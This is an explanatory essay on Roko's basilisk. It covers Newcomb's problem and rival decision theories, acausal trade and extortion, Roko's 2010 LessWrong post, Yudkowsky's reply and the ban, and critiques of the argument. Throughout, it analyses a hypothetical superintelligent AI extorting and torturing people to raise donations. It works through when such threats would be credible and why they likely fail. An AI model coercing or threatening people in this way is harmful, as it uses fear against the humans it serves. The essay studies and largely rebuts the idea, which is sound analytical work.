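# Roko's basilisk and the stronger forms of acausal extortion

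## The ideas behind the argument: prediction, correlated choices and threats

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of reasoning. In July 2010 a user of the community blog LessWrong called Roko argued that such a machine would have reason to punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. Other users mostly rejected the argument, and according to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems safe, scepticism about it has only grown since. The usual objection is that once the machine exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for what they did beforehand.

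That objection is probably right about the argument as Roko stated it. But it assumes a particular view of rational choice, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether that view is correct when someone else is predicting what the chooser will do, as happens in the basilisk argument.

The name "basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988) applied the word to information that harms whoever perceives it. Roko's argument fits this sense because hearing it would supposedly expose the hearer to the punishment. More broadly, an information hazard is information that can cause harm when people know it or spread it. Examples include the specifications of a dangerous technology and, on a smaller scale, a trigger for somebody's anxiety disorder.

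Roko had in mind a benevolent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed that an AI should aim at whatever humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky had also proposed a new theory of rational choice, which Roko used to argue against CEV.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Nearly all decision theories start from expected utility. An agent (a person, a company, a program, anything that chooses) considers the outcomes that an act might have, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the results:

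*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* if *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *a* is an act, *o* is an outcome, *U* is the value, or "utility", of the outcome, and the sum runs over every possible outcome. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that proponents of the theory regard maximising this sum as a requirement of practical rationality. They agree much less about how to read the word "if". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the main rival theories as different readings of it.

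Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the readings lead to different choices. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) credits it to the physicist William Newcomb, and it reached philosophers through a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. A player faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied the player and left. It put the million in box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected the player to take both.

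Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. A player who learns that she took only box B should expect $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000). If she learns that she took both boxes, she should expect $11,000, which is a 1 per cent chance of the million plus the sure thousand. So under EDT she should take only box B.

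Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. The predictor has gone, and nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Yudkowsky illustrates this reasoning by imagining that box B has no back and a friend is standing behind it. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she would want the player to take both.

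People who take one box nearly always leave richer than people who take both. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, much as it might pay a million dollars to anyone who believed the sky was green.

With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, far below 99 per cent, because the prize is a thousand times the sure gain. Even a very weak link between choice and prediction can therefore determine a decision if the stakes are large enough. This is partly why an enormous punishment in the far future can seem relevant to a choice made today.

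EDT has its own problem case, the smoking lesion. It imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A straightforward follower of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up $1,000 without improving her health. Followers of some refined versions of EDT do smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

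Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two cases by precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that may leave one worse off when the time comes. Before the predictor arrives, a follower of CDT would want to bind herself to take one box, because the predictor works from a model of how she reasons and her binding would cause it to fill the box. She would see no reason to bind herself against smoking, because that would not affect the lesion.

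### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The same split appears when the other party is a second chooser. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects, and each cares only about her own payoff. The Alignment Forum gives these amounts in dollars, with the player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
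| **Player defects** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy, in another room with identical information. A follower of CDT reasons that defecting pays $15 rather than $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 rather than $0 if the copy defects. Defecting is better either way, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each of them gets $1.

However, two of the four cells cannot occur, because the copy reaches the same conclusion as the player. The only possible payoffs are 10 each and 1 each. Logical decision theories take this into account by treating a choice as settling the output of every instance or prediction of the same decision procedure. A player who follows such a theory asks what their reasoning should conclude, given that the copy is reasoning the same way, and cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperation here, but because learning that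 one had cooperated would be good news.

A causal decision theorist can accept that the two choices will match and still defect, because her choice does not cause the copy's. Many people find that perverse when the other player is a perfect copy, but less so as the resemblance fades. Suppose the other player is merely similar and makes the same choice with probability *q*. If the player treats her own choice as evidence of the other's, cooperating is worth 10*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 15(1 − *q*), so cooperation wins only when *q* is above 62.5 per cent. This threshold is well above the one in Newcomb's problem, which shows that the degree of resemblance needed depends on the payoffs.

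People's choices can be correlated even if they are not copies of each other. Douglas Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for cooperation between people who expect to reason alike, and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* restates one of his games. Twenty people each receive a letter and cannot confer. Anyone who cooperates gives every other participant $2, and anyone who defects gives herself $5. If all of them defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38. A lone defector would get $43, but someone told that the other nineteen think as she does about such puzzles has little reason to expect to be the only one who defects.

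### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

A choice can be tied to a distant event that it does not cause. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) explains this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anybody who reads 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian display shows before light could have travelled between them. Neither calculator affects the other, but their displays are linked because both show the result of the same calculation. An observer who had not done the multiplication would be unsure what either display showed, even if she knew exactly how both machines started out, but she would still expect them to agree.

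Timeless decision theory applies this to choosing. It keeps CDT's causal diagrams but adds a node for the output of the agent's reasoning, and every copy or accurate simulation of that reasoning depends on this node. The agent then chooses as though she were setting that output. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box because the predictor's model of her depends on the node. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes because the lesion does not depend on it.

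Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* the same year, adds a stranger idea. An updateless agent follows the policy, a full plan of what to do in each situation, that looked best before she had seen anything, even after she learns which situation she is in. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. An updateless agent still pays, because the policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950 on average. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of CDT and EDT refuse at this stage, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

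Yudkowsky and Soares later stated the idea more generally as functional decision theory. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. Ordinary cause and effect is one form of this dependence, since a clerk who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. Coincidental similarity is not a form of it, since if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green would tell us nothing about the other's color. An agent following the theory holds fixed whatever does not depend on her function and asks which output would turn out best. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses among whole policies, as in updateless decision theory.

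Functional decision theory has its most awkward consequence when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if it expects the player to leave the thousand behind on seeing two full boxes. An agent who follows the theory leaves the thousand even when it can see the million. A critical essay, *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though the people who irrationally take one box mostly end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone disposed to take both will almost always find box B empty. I doubt that either side can settle this by appealing to the payoffs, since they agree about those. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by the situation the agent is actually in or by how agents who choose that way tend to fare.

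Functional decision theory also requires reasoning about logical impossibilities, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. A function's output is logically necessary, so asking what would happen if it were different is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. LessWrong's overview of logical decision theory accordingly describes functional decision theory as formally incomplete. The right answer seems clear in simple cases, but a confident claim about what a logical decision theorist would do in an elaborate contest of threats may go beyond what anyone has worked out.

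### Cooperation between agents who never meet

Acausal trade is mutually beneficial cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can each reason about what the other would do. In *Gems from the Wiki*, Fox describes each party as predicting what the other wants and doing it. The two may live too far apart to exchange signals, or one may live in the other's future. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* stresses that no reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement holds such a bargain together.

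In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and her own world has very little left. She can reduce it a bit more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create something worth 100 units to distant agents who value art and happiness. One of those distant agents lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that the distant agent could easily relieve. If the two think about this kind of problem in the same way, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps, and both do better than if each pursued only its own values. Oesterheld has to assume that the universe is large enough to contain many such agents, and that their decisions are correlated even though their values differ. The second assumption seems to me much harder to check.

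Each party must have reason to think that the other exists, and some idea of what the other wants and can provide. Each must also know enough about how the other makes decisions to distinguish a partner who helps only those who help in return from one who helps everybody or nobody. This knowledge must be mutual. In an example from LessWrong's overview, two agents who both follow a logical decision theory may still defect because one is sure that the other follows it but unsure whether the other knows the same about her.

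Computer programs that can read each other's code are the clearest example of the requirement. A program in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can cooperate only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This is safe, but it rules out cooperation with a program that would also cooperate but whose code is slightly different. A more flexible program might simulate its opponent and cooperate if the simulated opponent does. But two such programs playing each other would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it.

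LessWrong's overview describes a solution, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, rather than both failing to find a proof and defecting, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a suitable proof system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove S. Here, S is "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making S true. The proof system can follow that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S, and both programs cooperate.

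The programs didn't need to simulate each other or exchange messages, but each had the other's complete code. A person thinking about a machine that nobody has built yet has nothing comparable. Imperfect knowledge weakens the dependence between prediction and choice but doesn't always destroy it, and a large part of the dispute is over how much remains in a case like Roko's.

### Offers, threats and costly promises

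Some arrangements that work through prediction do not benefit both sides. In an example from the Alignment Forum, an agent named Alice lives before an agent named Bob but has read his code, so she knows what he will do once he exists. He will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. Alice will never meet Bob, but knowing this gives her a reason to leave the money.

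Bob's plan contains both an offer and a threat. A proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than if the proposer had never dealt with the target. Otherwise it is an offer. When the parties never meet, "dealing with" someone has to mean letting your actions depend on what they would choose. If Bob had only rewarded payment, Alice could have ignored him and been no worse off, and the arrangement would have been acausal trade. The punishment makes her worse off than she would have been without him. Acausal extortion (many writers say "acausal blackmail") is an attempt to influence an agent with a threat that the agent learns of only by reasoning about the threatener.

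Some demands that people resent in a negotiation count as offers under this test. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and one of them refuses any division that doesn't give him $6. If the other accepts, she gets $4, which is more than she would have had if they had never met, so the demand is an offer, although she may well call it extortion.

Parfit's hitchhiker shows why it is difficult for agents to have the offers without the threats. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, and followers of CDT and EDT would not pay. If they foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and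 the driver will probably leave them behind. A traveller who would not pay faces an expected loss of $990,000, and one who would pay faces an expected loss of $10,990. The traveller who keeps her word does better because she is willing to pay even when paying can no longer help her.

A threatener needs the same capacity. Suppose a target's compliance is worth 100 to the threatener and punishing a refusal means a loss of 10. Once the target has refused, carrying out the punishment only brings that loss. But if a known readiness to punish raises the chance of compliance from zero to 60 per cent, the policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10, or 56. An agent that can stick to the best policy after the moment for influence has passed, whether through precommitment or updateless choice, can keep a promise to the driver and can also carry out a threat like this one. If Bob follows CDT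 and has not bound himself, he can do neither, and Alice can see this in his code.

Promises and threats do differ in when they have to be carried out. The traveller has to pay when her promise succeeds, whereas a threatener has to carry out the threat, at a loss, only when it fails. A threatener therefore risks very little against a target who is sure to give in. Against a target who never gives in, the same policy loses 10 every time and gains nothing, and the case for refusing all blackmail starts from this result.

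## What Roko argued in 2010, and what happened to the post

Roko published his argument on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The "burden" was a problem about charity that he had described the day before, and it helps explain the threat from a future AI.

### The altruist's burden

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, Roko argued that people who give a great deal to effective causes suffer for it socially. Markets pay people for doing what others value, but nothing comparable rewards charity. Someone who gives away most of her money leaves less for a few people close to her, such as her partner, children and friends, who notice the loss and have a reason to retaliate. The benefit is spread across billions of people, who each gain so little that they don't notice or reward her.

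Roko drew some of his evidence from his own life. His involvement with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) had strained his relations with his family, and people thought he was weird. He thought the socially best amount for a Westerner to give was almost everything, although he knew of nobody who gave away 99.5 per cent of their disposable income. When commenters pointed out that a person could give 5 per cent and live very well, he agreed, but said this was still a compromise between doing well and doing good.

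In Roko's view, people had no selfish reason to give as much as they should, and a credible threat of punishment would provide one.

Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the organisation behind LessWrong. SIAI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to build a superintelligence that would preserve human values. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that criticises pseudoscience and fringe beliefs, people at SIAI were already discussing something like Roko's argument by July 2010. Stuart Armstrong had also written on LessWrong in March about acausal blackmail as a consequence of timeless decision theory.

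### The threat and the lottery ticket

Roko imagined a "positive singularity", explosive growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity. He wrote that the resulting AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but who had not given 100 per cent of their disposable income to the cause. The prospect of punishment would make people donate more, which would make a good outcome more likely. He thought an AI pursuing CEV might behave like this if it was an "acausal decision-maker", roughly, one that considered non-causal links between its own choices and other people's.

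People who had ignored existential risk would enjoy a world of plenty, while life would be hell for many of those who had worked to reduce it (Roko suggested the less generous half). Someone might give even more to escape punishment, but he thought this would make the AI more likely to want to punish her, presumably because there is more reason to threaten someone who responds to threats. He called the arrangement unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce, so in principle they can accept great harm to a few people for a larger benefit to others.

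RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* supplies numbers for the utilitarian calculation. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently powerful and benevolent AI might have saved them. Suppose that threatening donors brings the AI forward by one day, and that it then has to punish 1,000 people who did not give enough. It would have saved 150 lives for each person it punishes. A utilitarian AI would still count the suffering of those it punishes as a loss, so whether the threat is justified depends on how severe the punishment is and how much extra giving the threat produces.

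The "quantum billionaire trick" was Roko's way for a donor to escape punishment without giving up everything. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so someone who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch, at least if the draw depends on quantum chance. If she has firmly committed to giving all her winnings to AI research, some version of her donates a fortune, and Roko proposed that this would count as keeping her side of the bargain. The scheme also involved acausal trade with AIs in other branches that did not share human values. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

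This is probably the weakest part of the post. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has one chance in 200 million of winning $100 million. Averaged across branches by probability, the donor gives 50 cents. An AI that cared about the effect of donations would prefer that she donate the dollar directly, and an AI in a branch where she lost would receive nothing from her. The trick could work only if the AI gave credit for the commitment itself, and an AI that demanded everyone's entire disposable income seems unlikely to be so lenient.

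Roko did not conclude that people should help build such an AI. When another user objected in the comments that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people trying to reduce existential risk.

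### The argument in six premises

Roko's reasoning can be reconstructed as six premises:

1. A superintelligent AI of the kind he describes will probably exist.
2. It gains from having been built sooner, or from its creation having been more certain.
3. It can identify the people who knew about it and did not help, or it can recreate them.
4. Its choice to punish is correlated with their choice to help.
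5. It would therefore follow through, carrying out the punishment after they had refused.
6. The target has reason to care about the punishment and is able to comply.

If all six are true, someone who knows about the AI and holds back her money should expect it to punish her.

The word "probably" in premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. A few months after the post, Roko put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility could entirely remove a risk of that size by giving away all her disposable income. She should do so if the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as losing the income, and prolonged torture might well be. A critic therefore has to argue that the scenario is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, or that paying would not reduce the risk.

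The gain in premise 2 appears only if the AI evaluates whole policies without assuming that it exists, because an AI that already exists no longer risks never being built. If the threat caused the AI to be built earlier, the gain would also include the people it was in time to save. A benevolent AI would care about those people, so Roko could direct the argument at CEV without imagining a cruel machine.

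Premise 3 covers two different cases. If the AI arrives while the donors are still alive, it needs only a record of who knew about the danger and what they gave. Roko's central passage fits this case, since it describes punishing donors and doesn't mention copies of them. In many retellings, however, the AI tortures a simulation of someone who died long before. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the punishment this way and objects that the AI would have to reconstruct the person from information that no longer exists. The simulation version also depends more on premise 6, because the target has to care about a future copy much as she cares about herself. The argument is stronger when it concerns people who live to see the AI.

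Premise 4 relies on decision theory. Nothing the AI does can cause a donation in 2010. But a donor who works out what the AI would do is, very roughly, running the AI's reasoning in advance. To the extent that she gets it right, the AI's decision also determines her prediction. Roko claimed that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they had a better chance of simulating the AI. This was supposed to make the post dangerous to read. Someone who has never considered the AI cannot respond to its threat, so the AI has nothing to gain from a policy of punishing her.

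Premise 5 is harder to defend than Roko's word "precommitted" suggests. The AI cannot bind itself before it exists, and by the time it exists the donors have already made their choices. Its designers would have to build the commitment in, or the AI would have to choose updatelessly, which is probably what Roko meant by an acausal decision-maker. Even so, premise 5 does not follow from premise 4 alone, because the AI's choice could be correlated with the donors' choices while a policy of punishing them still did more harm than good by the AI's own standards.

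Premise 6 requires the target to know what the AI wants from her. Roko gave a definite answer, all of her disposable income. His lottery scheme suggests he thought many people would find that too much to pay.

Roko's conclusion about CEV depends on two claims beyond these six premises. He judged that it would be terrible for the AI to punish people who had tried to help, and he assumed that humans could still decide what kind of AI to build. In effect, he used premises 2 to 6 to argue that people should make premise 1 false.

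### Alice and Bob

The earlier example of acausal extortion makes the argument easier to follow. Alice lives before Bob, and he wants her to leave him money. In this version, both follow timeless or updateless decision theory, each knows the other's source code, and each knows that the other knows. Leaving the money would cost Alice 20, and after Bob is created he can do things that would be as bad for her as losing 50. The money is worth 100 to Bob, and carrying out his threat would be as bad for him as losing 10.

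Alice is certain that Bob will exist (premise 1), and he will be better off if she has left the money (premise 2). Once he exists, he can check whether she left it (premise 3). Alice predicts him by working through his code, so she has, in effect, a copy of him in her head. The copy does whatever Bob would do (premise 4).

Bob can therefore compare two policies. If he never punishes anyone, Alice foresees this and keeps her money, so he gets nothing. If he would punish her for not paying, she foresees that too and leaves the money, so he gets 100. He adopts the second policy (premise 5). Alice would rather lose 20 than 50, and she has the money, so she pays (premise 6).

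If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice would see in his code that he would never spend the 10, and she would keep her money.

The example shows that extortion across time is not obviously absurd, but it assumes most of what Roko had to argue for. Alice can read in Bob's code that he will punish her, but a human donor has to guess what a machine nobody has designed would do. Bob also has an easier job than Roko's AI, because he only has to check whether the money is there. He can then do things Alice would have hated, even if she is long dead, without finding or recreating her.

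The two cases also differ in how often the threat has to be carried out. Bob's threat succeeds, so he never has to spend the 10. In Roko's forecast, perhaps half of the people working on existential risk do not give enough and suffer for it, so the AI would have to carry out a great many threats. A benevolent AI would care about the people it was hurting, and would have to subtract that harm from whatever good the extra donations did.

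### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky soon replied in the comments. He began with "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", then told Roko in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail him. He wrote that only thinking about them could give them a motive to follow through. On this view, the target's own thinking can help make premise 4 true.

In the same comment, Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that the argument worked. He thought an obvious solution was to take part in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, although he admitted that nobody had yet proved this within timeless decision theory. People could leave any worthwhile trades to a friendly AI, which could probably also cancel out the effects of anyone who had given in to real blackmail, leaving the blackmailers with no motive. He doubted that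 anyone foolish enough to think about distant blackmailers knew enough detail for a threat to work, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion below it within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*. In a second comment he said that the post had caused psychological damage to some readers, and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He banned the subject from LessWrong, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

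Many people took Yudkowsky's anger as proof that he believed Roko. He later said on Reddit that it had been obvious to him that no AI pursuing CEV would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. But he had immediately thought of the whole class of similar scenarios, and he thought some unknown variant might be dangerous. He was also shocked that someone who believed future AIs would torture whoever thought of his idea had promptly posted it on the public internet. He called his outburst foolish and admitted he had not made clear that he wasn't endorsing Roko's claim. In 2014 he listed several obstacles that he thought any working version would have to overcome.

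He gave this explanation years later and had the most reason to justify himself, but it fits what he wrote in 2010. His reply referred to "distant superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers" in general, and he said even then that the right response was to ignore them. Still, readers in July 2010 could hardly have worked this out from an angry comment in which he called Roko an idiot and put his main warning in capitals.

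The ban was a poor response whether or not Roko's argument could be repaired. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, pointed out in 2015 that if someone might be able to repair the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by rebuking Roko in public. If nobody could, continuing to suppress it did nothing to show people how to handle real information hazards.

Roko left the site and deleted his other posts and comments. He returned briefly in December 2010 and wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the argument. In the same month a user protested against the ban by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time he saw the moderators censor a post. The emails were meant to encourage harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

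### How the ban spread the idea

Most of the users who replied to Roko had rejected his argument, and the deleted discussion contained many of their objections. After the deletion, outsiders knew that something was being kept secret but couldn't read the rebuttals. For several months people on LessWrong called Roko's post the "Forbidden Post". A user called cousin_it coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, based on another commenter's comparison with Langford's story, and by late 2012 noticeable numbers of people were searching for it on Google.

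RationalWiki became the main public source on the basilisk. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to its article about LessWrong, saying that the site had censored an idea so horrible that knowing about it made it more likely to come true. "Yes they really do believe that", the editor wrote. The evidence for this belief was Yudkowsky's reaction. LessWrong users could not easily reply on their own site because the subject was still banned there. RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article, partly because worried readers were writing to its editors for help.

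That article, *Roko's basilisk*, presents the argument as a futurist version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should devote themselves to God even if they doubt that he exists, because the possible reward and punishment are so much greater than what they would give up. On this reading, the basilisk is a reason to accept certain beliefs about the future of AI, or to pay for its development. The article later says that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV, but a reader who stops after the introduction could easily think that he was raising money.

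The article makes a fairer point when it says that Yudkowsky and LessWrong rejected the basilisk but advocated almost all of its premises. Many people there did think that a superintelligence was likely, that a copy of a person could be that person, and that distant agents could cooperate through prediction. A newcomer could easily have combined these ideas into something frightening. But these ideas support premises 1, 3 and 4 much better than premise 5, and someone can accept all of them without believing that the AI would punish anybody.

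*Slate* brought the story to a wider audience in July 2014 with David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that the basilisk endangered only people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory, since the AI would blackmail people only if it saw that blackmail worked on them. This explains reasonably well why premise 4 matters, but it treats timeless decision theory as if it clearly required people to give in. Auerbach did not claim that the basilisk was likely to exist. He said that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the argument required, but he did not show how many. Gwern, a longtime user of the site, said that only a few seemed to take it very seriously, and about four in five respondents to a self-selected survey in 2016 reported no anxiety about it.

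Bensinger tried to correct the record in October 2015, when LessWrong lifted the ban and published its own page on the subject. He wrote that Roko's post had appeared on a site where almost anybody could post, and that its readers had mostly rejected it. More importantly, he said, outside accounts had reversed Roko's conclusion. Roko had argued that people should not build a certain kind of AI because it would punish those who hadn't donated, but journalists reported that he thought they should build it. *Business Insider*, for example, drew the moral that people had better help the robots. Bensinger knew of no case in which anyone had used the argument to ask for money, and he suspected that news sites had repeated RationalWiki's description.

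Bensinger was right about Roko's purpose, but the misreading has some basis in the post. Roko wanted people to collectively avoid building the AI. He also considered what an individual should do if she expected somebody to build it anyway, and suggested the lottery ticket as a way she might satisfy its demand. For that person, the argument does give a reason to comply.

The correction had a limited effect. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 Freethought Blogs post, describes an AI that coerces people into "doing the right thing", which is to build it. The post doesn't mention that Roko was arguing against this. In a retelling by The Conversation, people guarantee their own obsolescence if they help the AI and risk eternal punishment if they refuse. That omits the feature Roko cared about most, since he was worried about an AI that had otherwise turned out well. *I probably should have worked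 in a Matrix reference*, which discusses Yudkowsky as an author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still calls the basilisk a "belief" from his website. The basilisk has also appeared in songs, novels and television series, and a shared joke about it brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together.

In her paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form outside any recognised religion. Because Roko's post had been deleted, she had to cite a copy on RationalWiki.

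Roko's argument has religious parallels. *Roko's basilisk* suggests reading "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". It notes that many Christian and Islamic theologians have held that people who never hear of the true religion may be saved, while those who hear of it and reject it go to hell. Roko's AI likewise spares the ignorant and punishes people who knew. These parallels may help explain why the idea frightened some people and seemed ridiculous to others, but they don't show whether any of its premises is false.

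The comparison also fails on the reason for the punishment. A God who punishes unbelievers might do so because they deserve it, whether or not the prospect of hell ever changed anyone's mind. Roko's AI punishes people only because the expectation of punishment was supposed to make them donate, and by the time it can act they have either donated or not.

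## The defence that punishment would gain the threatener nothing

Once Roko's AI exists, punishing the people who kept their money would use energy and computing time but bring in no extra donations. An AI that follows CDT would therefore leave them alone. Most of Roko's first readers rejected premise 5 for roughly this reason, and in 2014 Yudkowsky called this lack of incentive the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

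The objection applies even if a superintelligence could torment a few thousand people with a minute fraction of its resources, because it would still be using those resources for no benefit.

### Why the causal form does not settle the matter

An agent who reasons this way also defects against her exact copy, and she stays stranded in the desert because she cannot honestly promise to pay the driver. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should do better in those cases needs a different theory of choice, and an AI that followed that theory might punish the donors.

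Yudkowsky, who had proposed one of the alternatives, accepted this in his 2014 statement. He wrote that people who argue against mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are usually, by implication, arguing against this obstacle as well. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023) quotes the statement at length and thinks it is still a fairly good explanation of why the basilisk fails. Raemon, who helps to moderate LessWrong, wrote the post for people frightened by the subject.

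An updateless AI can carry out a threat for the same reason that an updateless traveller pays the driver once she is safe in the city. If a policy of punishing people who refuse to give would have made more people give, the AI may punish them even though it is too late for anyone to give.

Some alternatives to CDT do not have this consequence. Suppose an AI follows EDT and has already seen that a potential donor kept her money. Punishing her would not be evidence that she had donated, so this AI has no more reason to punish her than a follower of CDT. Premise 5 therefore requires an AI that chooses updatelessly, or one whose designers have bound it in advance to punish. The causal objection fails for such an AI, so a critic has to show that a policy of punishing would not have raised donations.

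### Telling a commitment from a bluff

Yudkowsky's second obstacle is meant to show that punishment would gain the threatener nothing. He argued that a blackmailing AI wants people to believe it will punish them, but does not want to spend anything on doing so. If they believe the threat anyway, it has no need to carry it out.

The payoffs from the example of Alice and Bob make this concrete, with Alice's first in each cell:

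| | Bob would punish a refusal | Bob is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | −20, 100 | −20, 100 |
| **Alice refuses** | −50, −10 | 0, 0 |

Bob does equally well in both columns if Alice pays, and better as a bluffer if she refuses. He has a reason to make the threat real only if doing so changes what Alice does. In the original story it does, because she can read his code and would notice a bluff. If she cannot read his code, she has to decide without knowing which column she is in, so Bob should bluff.

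Yudkowsky compared this with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that her cooperation will be matched. To rule this out, the other player needs very strong knowledge of how her opponent makes decisions. In the basilisk case, the AI "defects" by letting people believe that it will torture people and then not torturing anybody. To be sure that it won't defect, a target must understand it well enough to distinguish an AI that would punish her from one that only seems likely to.

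Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might manage this if they knew a great deal about each other and were both eager to cooperate, but he did not think any human could. As he understood it, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up to be blackmailed, even if they tried.

A human target also has no motive to try to verify the threat. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma both gain if they can trust each other, so each wants to understand the other and to be understood. Alice, by contrast, gains nothing by being able to verify Bob's threat. If she can't verify it, he has no reason to make it real, and she would rather he were bluffing. Yudkowsky asked why anybody would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer an incentive.

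This obstacle works mainly against premise 4. The objection is that a human's opinion about the AI does not depend on what the AI would actually do, even if the AI is updateless and fully able to keep a commitment.

Raemon makes the same point about people who worry that they have already "simulated" the AI by thinking about it. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting a specific, conditional deal with a superintelligence, because the deal would require modelling the superintelligence in great detail, and "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count".

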